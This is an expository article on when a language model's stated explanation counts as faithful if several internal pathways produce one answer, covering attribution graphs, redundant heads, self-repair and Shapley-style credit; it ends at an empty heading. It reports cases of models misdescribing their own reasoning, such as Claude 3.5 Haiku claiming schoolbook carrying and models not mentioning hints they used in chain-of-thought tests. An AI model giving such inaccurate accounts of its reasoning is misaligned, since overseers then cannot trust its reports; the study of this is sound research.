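# Standards for faithful explanation when several internal pathways produce one answer

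## Several internal routes to one answer

Researchers call a language model's explanation of its answer faithful when it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer, not merely when it sounds convincing. This is clear enough if a single computation leads to the answer, but a model may run several side by side. A *pathway* is a set of internal components that together carry one line of computation from the input towards the answer. The *stated explanation*, the account a model gives in words before or after answering, usually describes only one line of reasoning. Most definitions of faithfulness don't specify how many of the pathways it has to name, or which ones.

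### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found them with an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of "features" that each respond to something a person can often recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The graph shows which features strengthened which others on one prompt, and which contributed to the answer.

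For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. This estimate only has to be roughly right, because the other pathway determines the last digit. That pathway detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, looks up the pair in what amounts to a memorised addition table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Both pathways feed the output, and together they give the correct sum, 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

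Neither pathway would be enough alone. An estimate near 92 fits 91 and 93 as well as 95, and a last digit of 5 fits 45 and 85. Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit features active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the volume number and the journal's founding date together imply the year 1995. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate components supply it and the rest of the number. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a related division in other models, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change the predicted digit at one position by intervening on its group.

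Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the coming request for an explanation had not caused the model to switch to the schoolbook method. The explanation is partly right, since the model does rely on knowing what 6 and 9 make. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the answer's size instead of a carried 1 and a column of tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through whatever circuitry training happened to produce.

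The case shows that such a mismatch can occur, but it is little evidence of how common the mismatch is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even those graphs simplify what the model does.

### Redundant pathways and self-repair

In the addition case the pathways divide the work, but pathways can also duplicate it. Two pathways are *redundant* if either would produce the answer without the other. An explanation that names one of them then describes a route that could have produced the answer.

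The most thoroughly studied example of duplication comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences like one in which Mary and John go to the store and "John gave a drink to" is naturally followed by "Mary". The paper identifies 26 heads that produce most of this behavior. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name-mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The usual measure of success is the *margin*, the model's score for its answer minus its score for a rival answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Over the test sentences, the margin averaged 3.56,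 and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues studied what a head contributes using *ablation*, which means switching off or overwriting a component and observing how the model's output changes. They replaced the head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the head's information about grammar but removes its information about which name appeared twice. Setting the head's output to zero would have been simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual level of activity.

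Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail without its name movers, but when they ablated all of them together, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they labelled the eight most influential "backup name-mover heads". A *dormant backup* is a component that contributes nothing in normal running but takes over when another one fails, unlike a redundant pathway, which is already running. The term fits the GPT-2 heads only roughly, because they behave in varied ways before the ablation and some already resemble name movers. The distinction still matters, because an explanation that omits a redundant pathway leaves out part of what produced the answer, while a dormant backup would have contributed only if another component had failed. Dormant backups are also easy to overlook. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements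 on each component of the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Ablating a layer in the middle of the network would have substantially lowered the favoured answer's score, but later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Some of this compensation came from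 layers that contributed more to the answer, and the rest came from late layers that normally lower its score but lowered it less once it had dropped.

The broader name for the phenomenon is *self-repair*, in which later components change their behaviour in ways that compensate for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing how much a head adds directly to the answer's score with how far the score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 counts as self-repair. They found it in several model families, for single heads and on ordinary text, but the amount varied widely from one word to the next and the repair was seldom complete. Perhaps 30% of it came from a normalisation step that rescales the model's internal signals and so amplifies whatever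 remains after the ablation, which makes an answer that survives ablation weak evidence for a second pathway.

Components also work against each other when none has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Part of what a component writes may therefore be gone a layer later, so its measured contribution to the answer depends on the layer at which it is measured.

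The evidence for outright duplication goes beyond GPT-2. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain small groups of neurons in language models from three families, using questions that require combining two facts. It found that more than one group of neurons could be sufficient for the same behaviour. It also found that two common methods of ablation, setting a neuron to zero and replacing its activity with a sample from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

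### What a faithful explanation has to match

Most of this literature starts from the definition of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and warn that high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

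The definition presupposes that there is a reasoning process to represent. Jacovi and Goldberg asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. Finding no standard answer, they collected the assumptions that other researchers' tests relied on, without endorsing them, and left their merit to later work. One, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Multiple pathways are a problem for this assumption because different procedures can agree on every two-digit sum, as can a program that carries the 1 and one that combines a size estimate with a last digit. A test based on matching outputs cannot rule out Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying, because carrying also gives 95.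 Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, reject the Model Assumption for language models for a different reason, which is that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt on different runs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information about the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They called the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for ways to say when a method is faithful enough to use. They meant that faithfulness could vary across models and tasks, or across regions of the input. For example, a method might be faithful for film reviews but not for question answering. The standards below depend on extending this idea to grade an explanation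 of a single answer by how many of its pathways it names, which Jacovi and Goldberg did not propose.

### Inputs, pathways and written steps

The term "the reasoning process" causes trouble partly because studies of faithfulness use it for three different things: influential parts of the input, internal pathways, and the steps of a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which defines faithfulness by four requirements of its own, discusses failures of all three kinds side by side.

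In a hint test, a researcher puts a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether the model, having adopted it, mentions the hint. In one set of results that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When a model doesn't mention the hint, its explanation omits an influential part of the input, but the test doesn't show which pathway the hint acted through or whether other pathways were leading to the same answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that such an omission may just be incompleteness, since a short text cannot list every factor. The addition case has the opposite problem, because the model's account of carrying includes all four digits of the two numbers, and so covers all the relevant input, but describes the pathways incorrectly.

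Barez and colleagues describe a model whose written reasoning computes the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment. The final answer is right, so something other than the written calculation must have supplied the number. A common way to test a step is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls chains of thought that fail this kind of test "decorative", but acknowledges that redundancy can produce the same result. If a model has several independent pathways, each sufficient for the answer, deleting a step may disrupt one pathway while the others still produce the same answer, so a step the model was using can look decorative.

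A written step can also serve as an input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier findings that, while a model reasons in text, several parallel pathways write the answer at once, and each draws on a different part of the context: the question, the worked examples in the prompt, or the chain of thought so far. The chain of thought then feeds one pathway among several, and whether it counts as a faithful explanation depends on what it must include about the others.

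### Four standards

Even for someone who cares only about pathways, "the reasoning process" doesn't refer to one thing when several are running. Lindsey and colleagues give a factual example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out internally that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". A shortcut also runs alongside this two-step route and leads towards Austin without the intermediate step. An explanation that mentions Texas accurately describes the two-step route but leaves out the shortcut.

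*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of this ambiguity. Two internal components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Someone who only compares inputs with outputs can explain the system by A alone or by B alone, and both explanations fit perfectly. A preference for simpler explanations cannot break the tie if it treats A and B alike, but interventions can. If the input is 0 and an experimenter forces B to 1, the output becomes 1, while an explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. With enough such interventions, only the explanation naming both components predicts every result. These interventions show which components can drive the output, but not whether someone who asks why the system gave a 1 needs to hear about both.

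Wang and colleagues had met the same problem with circuits. They imagined a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does. Either circuit alone is faithful in their sense, meaning that it performs the task about as well as the whole model. They wanted explanations to include both, so they added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to also behave alike after ablations. McGrath and colleagues raised a harder version of the problem for self-repair, asking whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed.

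Four standards for stated explanations cover the main ways of resolving this problem. Few authors defend them under these names, and some standards are only implicit in a definition or a metric.

- The *dominant-pathway standard* counts an explanation as faithful if it names the pathway that contributed most to the answer.
- The *threshold standard* asks it to name every pathway whose contribution exceeds a set share.
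- The *any-sufficient-pathway standard* asks it to name at least one sufficient set that was running, where a sufficient set is a set of pathways that yields the answer with all the others switched off.
- The *behavioural standard* judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict or monitor what the model does, without matching it to internal pathways.

The dominant-pathway and threshold standards both require measuring how much each pathway contributed. The obvious method, switching off each pathway in turn, fails for 36 + 59. If neither pathway can produce 95 alone, switching off either one prevents the model from reaching the answer, so each appears to account for the whole answer.

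## How to divide credit for an answer among pathways

Switching off one pathway at a time gives too much credit when a model needs both pathways, but too little when pathways duplicate each other. If either of two pathways would produce the answer, switching off one doesn't change the answer, so neither appears to have contributed. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been sufficient. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is rare among everyday events but very common in neural networks, and that tests on single components therefore systematically miss redundant causes. Finding these causes may require searching over sets of components.

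The best-known way to divide credit using sets of pathways is the *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the pathways, and the winnings are their joint effect, such as a higher score for the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and three pathways are active when it answers "Austin". The numbers below are invented, but two of the pathways resemble the shortcut and the two-step route that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

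- Recall (R) goes straight from Dallas to Austin.
- Derivation (D) works out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.
- The cue (C) picks up a hint in the prompt, such as an earlier mention of Texas, and strengthens the derivation. It does nothing for recall and cannot produce the answer alone.

A *value function* $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to each set $S$ of pathways that an experimenter leaves running while ablating the rest. Here, $v(S)$ is the margin, the score of "Austin" minus the score of a rival such as "Houston".

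| Pathways running | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| D | 3 |
| R | 6 |
| D and C | 6 |
| R and D | 6 |
| R and C | 6 |
| R, D and C | 6 |

The model gives the answer whenever the margin is at least 3, so recall alone is enough, and so is derivation alone. Removing any one pathway from the full set leaves the margin at 6. One-at-a-time ablation therefore scores all three at zero, although together they raise the margin from 0 to 6.

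### The Shapley value

The Shapley calculation starts with every pathway off and switches them on one at a time. Each pathway's credit is the change in the margin when it comes on. In the order D, C, R, derivation raises the margin from 0 to 3, the cue raises it from 3 to 6, and recall adds nothing because the margin is already at 6. Another order would give different credits, so a pathway's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

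| Order | R adds | D adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| R, C, D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D, R, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, C, R | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C, R, D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D, R | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In general, for $n$ pathways, the Shapley value of pathway $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\right]$$

where $B_i$ is the set of pathways that came on before $i$ in a given order. Recall gets about 58% of the margin, derivation 33% and the cue 8%. Recall comes out ahead because it reaches the full margin unaided, while derivation needs the cue to do so. The cue earns its credit from a single order, the one in which it comes on after derivation and before recall.

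The usual argument for this formula is that no other satisfies a short list of conditions. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied them to the parts of a neural network. In terms of pathways, they are:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the total, here 3.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.
- *Null contribution*: a pathway gets zero if adding it never changes the value, whichever others are running.
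- *Symmetry*: two pathways get equal credit if swapping one for the other never changes the value.
- *Additivity*: if the value is a sum of two measures, a pathway's credit is the sum of its credits on each. Its credit over a hundred prompts is then the total of its credits on the individual prompts.

The uniqueness result favours the Shapley value only if one wants all four conditions. Efficiency is the most contestable here, because it requires the full 6 to be divided among the pathways even when removing any one of them would have had no effect.

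Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, with the classifier's accuracy as the value function. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect, so the scores had evidently identified filters that mattered as a group.

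They could only estimate these values from a sample of orders, because exact values require the network's output for every subset of components. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, from 8 for three pathways to 1,024 for ten, and language models have far more components than that. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores all 704 attention heads of the small model TinyLlama on school mathematics problems, but it uses an approximation based on pairs of heads. Such approximations introduce measurement error, in addition to the choices that the rest of this section describes.

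### Banzhaf values

The *Banzhaf value* is the main alternative. It uses the same gains but weights them differently, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* by writing both measures as one formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} p_T\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\right]$$

The sum runs over every set $T$ of the other pathways. The Banzhaf value weights each set equally, by $1/2^{n-1}$. The Shapley value assigns the same total weight to each set *size*, divided equally among the sets of that size.

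The recall pathway adds 6 when no other pathway is running, 3 when only derivation is running, 6 when only the cue is running, and 0 when both are. The Shapley weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives recall a credit of 3.5. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4 each, which gives recall 3.75. The same Banzhaf calculation gives derivation 2.25 and the cue 0.75.

These add up to 6.75, which is more than the margin, so they aren't portions of it. Rescaled to percentages, they are about 56%, 33% and 11%. The ranking is the same as before, but the cue has a larger share because the one situation in which it helps now has a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/6. The model hasn't changed, so a difference of this size between two reported shares may come entirely from the formula.

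### What the value function measures

Changing what the value function measures can have a larger effect. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" may care only that it did, not by what margin. The value can then be 1 if the answer appears (a margin of at least 3) and 0 if it doesn't.

Recall and derivation are now interchangeable, since each produces the answer alone and neither adds anything once the other is running. The cue never makes a difference, because derivation produces the answer without it. Symmetry requires equal credit for recall and derivation, null contribution requires zero for the cue, and efficiency requires the credits to add up to one, so recall and derivation get one half each.

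Recall is the strongest pathway if credit is measured by margin, but no pathway is strongest if credit is measured by whether the answer appears. In the second case, an explanation cannot meet a standard that requires it to name the strongest pathway. The division of credit also depends on the cutoff. If the model needed a margin of at least 4, derivation alone would no longer be enough to produce the answer. Recall would get two thirds of the credit, and derivation and the cue would get one sixth each.

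Both value functions are useful. The margin measures how much it would take to change the answer, which helps in judging whether the model would answer the same way under slightly different conditions. But it also gives recall credit for more strength than the model needed for this answer. The all-or-nothing value ignores that extra strength, so it treats a pathway that barely reaches the cutoff the same as one that far exceeds it.

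Researchers who apply Shapley values to a model's inputs have argued about such choices too. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) calls the right choice of value function a "long-standing debate". Much of the debate is about what should replace an input that is missing from the set. The replacement can be drawn from all the values that input takes in the data, or only from values that fit with the inputs still present, to avoid unrealistic combinations. The choice of value function can determine whether an input gets any credit. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that SHAP, a widely used method, can give positive credit to a variable that the model doesn't use, while other value functions give it zero. Ablating a pathway involves a similar decision about what replaces its output.

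Two analyses can use the same score but different players. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) uses the log-odds of answer A against answer B, a kind of margin, and sets up two games on the same prompt. The players in the first game are edits to the intact prompt, and those in the second are pieces of the original text, restored one by one to a prompt in which everything has been replaced. Both games use the same Shapley formula, but the credits measure different things. Likewise, a report that "recall contributed 58%" means little without the value function, the ablation method and the list of pathways compared.

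A value function can produce many numbers instead of one. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the entire output of a face-generating network as the value, and calculates how much each unit contributes to every pixel of 32 images. For a language model, the equivalent would be to calculate each pathway's contribution to the score of every possible next word. This avoids choosing a rival answer in advance, but it produces thousands of rankings of the pathways instead of one.

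### When either would do and when both are needed

The all-or-nothing value reveals a more basic ambiguity, which is that models that combine pathways differently can have the same Shapley values. Suppose either of two pathways, A and B, can produce the answer alone in one model, while another model needs both. Each pathway's Shapley value is one half in both models. If the pathways are switched on one at a time, the first gets all the credit when either is enough, and the last gets it when both are needed. Each pathway comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its average credit is the same in both models.

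These cases receive the same credits, but they are very different for someone judging an explanation. If the model both recalled the answer and derived it, an explanation that mentions only recall still describes a complete route to the answer. For 36 + 59, the model needs both the size estimate and the last digit, so an explanation that mentions only the last digit describes a process that could not have produced 95.

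A third number separates them. The *interaction* between two pathways is the amount by which their joint value differs from the sum of their separate values:

$$I(A,B) = v(A \text{ and } B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either pathway alone is enough to produce the answer, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary. A value of zero means each pathway adds the same amount whether or not the other is running. Researchers usually call a negative interaction *redundancy* and a positive one *synergy*.

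With a third pathway in play, the interaction between two can depend on whether the third is running. In the worked example, using the margin again:

| Pair | Third pathway off | Third pathway on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and D | −3 | −6 | −4.5 |
| D and C | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| R and C | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

The last column is the *Shapley interaction index*, which extends the Shapley value to pairs. It correctly shows recall and derivation as substitutes, and derivation and the cue as complements. But that second interaction disappears while recall is running, because the margin is then already at 6, so an experimenter who made only small changes to the intact model would miss it. The figure for recall and the cue is negative, even though the cue has no effect on recall, because each can make up for what derivation lacks, and having one reduces what the other can add.

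Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that Shapley values fail to separate these kinds of influence, and connects them with older ideas about causes. Changing either of two redundant causes is enough to affect the outcome, while synergistic causes must both be changed. Jansma's own measure averages over the states a system can be in, so its labels depend on which states are typical. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and each input is 1 with probability *p*. Setting one input then affects the output only if the other is 0, so Jansma's measure assigns a share of 1 − *p* to redundancy and *p* to synergy. For an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, the shares are reversed. The two systems therefore get identical profiles at *p* = ½, which shows that a measure of what pathways do on average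 can fail to distinguish cases that matter for explaining one answer.

### The limits of pairwise scores

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that measuring interactions between pairs still does not capture every interaction. Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an output that is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs does not help predict the output, because it depends on all three. Some standard pairwise measures give every pair a score of zero and so miss the effect. Others give each pair +¼ or −¼, which spreads an effect of all three inputs over pairs that have no effect of their own.

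Aghilar and colleagues say that this is an exact result about one kind of system, not a universal impossibility. It is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The failure comes from stopping at pairs, since the single number their proof calculates for the three inputs jointly, +½ or −½, does capture the effect.

They propose to describe each component by three numbers instead of one. These come from how much the component adds in different company:

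- its *unique* contribution is the least it adds to any set of the others;
- its *redundant* contribution is what it adds alone, minus that minimum;
- its *synergistic* contribution is the most it adds to any set, minus what it adds alone.

In the worked example, each pathway adds nothing to at least one set of the others, so all the unique contributions are zero. Recall adds 6 alone and never more, so it is entirely redundant (0, 6, 0). Derivation adds 3 alone and 6 after the cue, so it is half redundant and half synergistic (0, 3, 3). The cue adds nothing alone but 3 after derivation, so it is entirely synergistic (0, 0, 3). These numbers reflect the pathways' roles much better than 3.5, 2 and 0.5 do. But they don't identify which partner a pathway works with, and because they are calculated from extremes, a single unusual combination can determine them.

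Aghilar and colleagues tried this on the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They chose ten of its attention heads and, on five samples of 30 prompts, measured the margin with each of the 1,024 possible subsets running. Some heads looked unimportant alone but mattered in combination. One name-mover head, which copies the name to the output, lowered the margin by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten running. With the most favourable set of other heads, it raised the margin by 0.78. This makes sense if a name mover depends on other heads to direct it to the right name.

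Each pair's scores are the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy that appeared with any set of the other heads. The clearest redundancy was between an induction head and a duplicate-token head, which scored 0.226 for redundancy and zero for synergy. Both help detect that a name has occurred twice, so it is plausible that one can replace the other. Of all the combinations of roles, an induction head with an S-inhibition head, which steers attention away from the repeated name, had the most synergy. Those pairs averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, as expected of successive steps in one computation.

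The results for heads with the same role are less clear. The paper describes such pairs as mainly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy. The four S-inhibition heads averaged 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the same four averaged 0.148 for synergy and 0.158 for redundancy. Whether two components count as synergistic or redundant can therefore depend on how many others the experimenter includes.

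### Whether redundant pathways deserve credit

These measures describe redundancy, but they don't settle whether a redundant pathway should get credit. The Shapley value gives it some. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) regards this as a failure when the goal is to decide which of several AI models an organisation could retire. It proves that a model can have a positive Shapley value even when a mixture of the others reproduces its behaviour exactly. On this view, Shapley values are for sharing rewards fairly among contributors, not for finding which ones can be removed without loss.

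Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, make a similar distinction and propose taking the minimum of the gains that the Shapley value averages. A component then gets credit only if it adds something in every order. Their example has three variables in a chain, where each is the one before it plus some noise and the last one drives the outcome. The last variable contains all the information the others have about the outcome. Its Shapley value is 11/6, but the others get 5/6 and 2/6. Taking the minimum gives the last variable 1 and the others zero, which is the right result for someone deciding which variables to keep.

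In the worked example, MinShap gives zero to recall, derivation and the cue. Each zero is correct in that removing that pathway alone has no effect. Together the zeros are misleading, because removing all three pathways would leave a margin of 0. Zheng and Raskutti define their goal as the smallest set that preserves the full value, which here is recall alone. Scoring components one by one finds that set only if there is just one minimal set. Here there are two, recall by itself and derivation with the cue, and the scores identify neither.

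MinShap also relies on a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that a component that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The cue violates this condition because it adds 0 alone and 3 after derivation. Any pair of pathways that the model needs together also violates it. For 36 + 59, the size estimate and the last digit each add nothing alone, so both would get a minimum of zero, even though losing either one destroys the answer. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that the condition may fail in circuits with strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or components that change their behaviour under ablation, as in self-repair. They tested the method on simulated data and on small datasets such as wine ratings and house prices, and left large neural networks to future work.

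The strongest objection to crediting redundancy comes from research on prompts. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller asking the way to a café. One person says to turn left, another repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly credit the original advice and give almost nothing to the repetition, which added no information. Crediting the repetition would create the illusion that many sources agreed, and would let an attacker make a malicious instruction look more important by repeating it.

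Sengupta and colleagues' method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by how much information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, since neither adds anything to the other. In the café example, RISE therefore credits neither the original advice nor its repetition, although they want to credit the person who spoke first. To do that, the score would have to account for order. Their experiments give RISE mixed support. On a measure of how far duplication distorts the scores, where lower is better, RISE got 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a method that removes parts of the prompt and 0.29 for one based on the model's attention.

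RISE scores pieces of text, and Sengupta and colleagues say that it isn't meant to explain internal pathways. Their worry about false agreement is also weaker for pathways, because recall and derivation are different computations that happen to reach the same answer, whereas a repeated sentence is the same evidence twice. If a fault in one pathway would leave the other working, crediting both gives accurate information about how secure the answer is.

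Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "importance", for two properties. A pathway can contribute to an answer without being indispensable to it, as recall and derivation both do. MinShap and RISE are designed to find what is indispensable. An explanation of how the model reached "Austin" has to describe what contributed, so it can't be based on a measure that gives every pathway zero. The Shapley value avoids that result, but its credits don't show which sets of pathways would have been enough to produce the answer. The value function itself contains that information. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rules out the Shapley value for combining explanations built from minimal sufficient sets, because the Shapley calculation also uses other sets.

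## The view that an explanation must name the strongest pathway

Shapley values rank pathways by how much they contribute to the answer, but the dominant-pathway standard requires identifying only the top-ranked one. Most of the support for this standard comes from work on explanation in general, not from studies of internal pathways.

### The case for naming the main cause

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things and concluded that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead pick one or two. For example, psychologists use a story about a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, and people cite only a handful of them.

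Extra detail can also do harm. In one experiment that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assumed that anything they heard must matter. The effect disappeared when people learned that the facts were selected at random. Listing a minor pathway beside the main one might weaken an explanation's main point in the same way.

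The main cause is also the most useful one for predicting the margin. Across the eight combinations of pathways in the worked example, whether recall is running accounts for 53% of the variation in the margin, compared with 19% for derivation and 2% for the cue. Recall and derivation are equally useful for predicting whether "Austin" appears, and knowing about either one alone gives the right prediction for six of the eight combinations.

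An explanation can leave out causes without being misleading. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares simplified explanations of AI systems with idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules never interact, but it still helps people understand gases, partly by indicating that the interactions make no important difference. Other idealisations leave out factors that do matter so that one causal pattern is easier to see. A model of why vampire bats share food treats the population as infinite and asexual to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours. An explanation of "Austin" that mentions only recall is more like the bat model, because derivation's contribution isn't negligible.

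Fleisher was defending methods such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to a system's behaviour around one input, not explanations that language models write about themselves. People who use the gas law can also find out where it becomes inaccurate, whereas a model's stated explanation usually doesn't indicate that it omits anything. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, is less optimistic even about the methods Fleisher defended, and finds that leading ways of scoring the importance of inputs fail as idealisations.

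Miller and Fleisher give good reasons for brevity, but neither holds that a short explanation should keep the cause that contributed most. For Fleisher, the choice depends on what the audience needs to understand. Miller reports that people favour causes that are abnormal, intentional or new to the listener. They blame the Challenger shuttle disaster on faulty seals and not on the oxygen in the air, although the explosion required both. People may also prefer a necessary cause to one that has a substitute. If either of two mutations would give a beetle long wings, but only at a certain temperature, the temperature is the better explanation. By that criterion, the best explanation of "Austin" would be that the question mentions Dallas, since both recall and derivation depend on it. That explanation is true but doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

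### Applying the standard

In the worked example, recall has the highest Shapley value, so a faithful explanation must mention that the model went straight from Dallas to Austin. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is not a faithful explanation on its own, even though the model also did that computation and it would have produced the answer alone. This standard is demanding because most people would give that explanation, and a model that learned to explain from human text may well do the same.

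The standard also needs a rule about explanations that name pathways besides the strongest one. If it allows them without restriction, a model can pass by listing every plausible pathway. But a ban would reject an explanation that mentions both recall and derivation, which is more informative than one that mentions recall alone. A reasonable compromise is to allow additional pathways as long as the explanation presents the strongest as the main one.

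That compromise resembles an existing criterion. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) call an explanation method *order-faithful* if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They regard this as necessary for faithfulness. The criterion is stricter than the dominant-pathway standard because it covers the whole ranking, but it applies to concepts in the input and to methods that assign scores.

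*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) turns order-faithfulness into a measure of how often a method puts two changes to the input in the right order. Such a measure can give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong pathway as strongest. Ten pathways form 45 pairs, and an explanation that swaps only the first and second still gets 44 of them right.

Models have some ability to report which factors most influenced their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their decisions was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

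### Comparing influence with explanations

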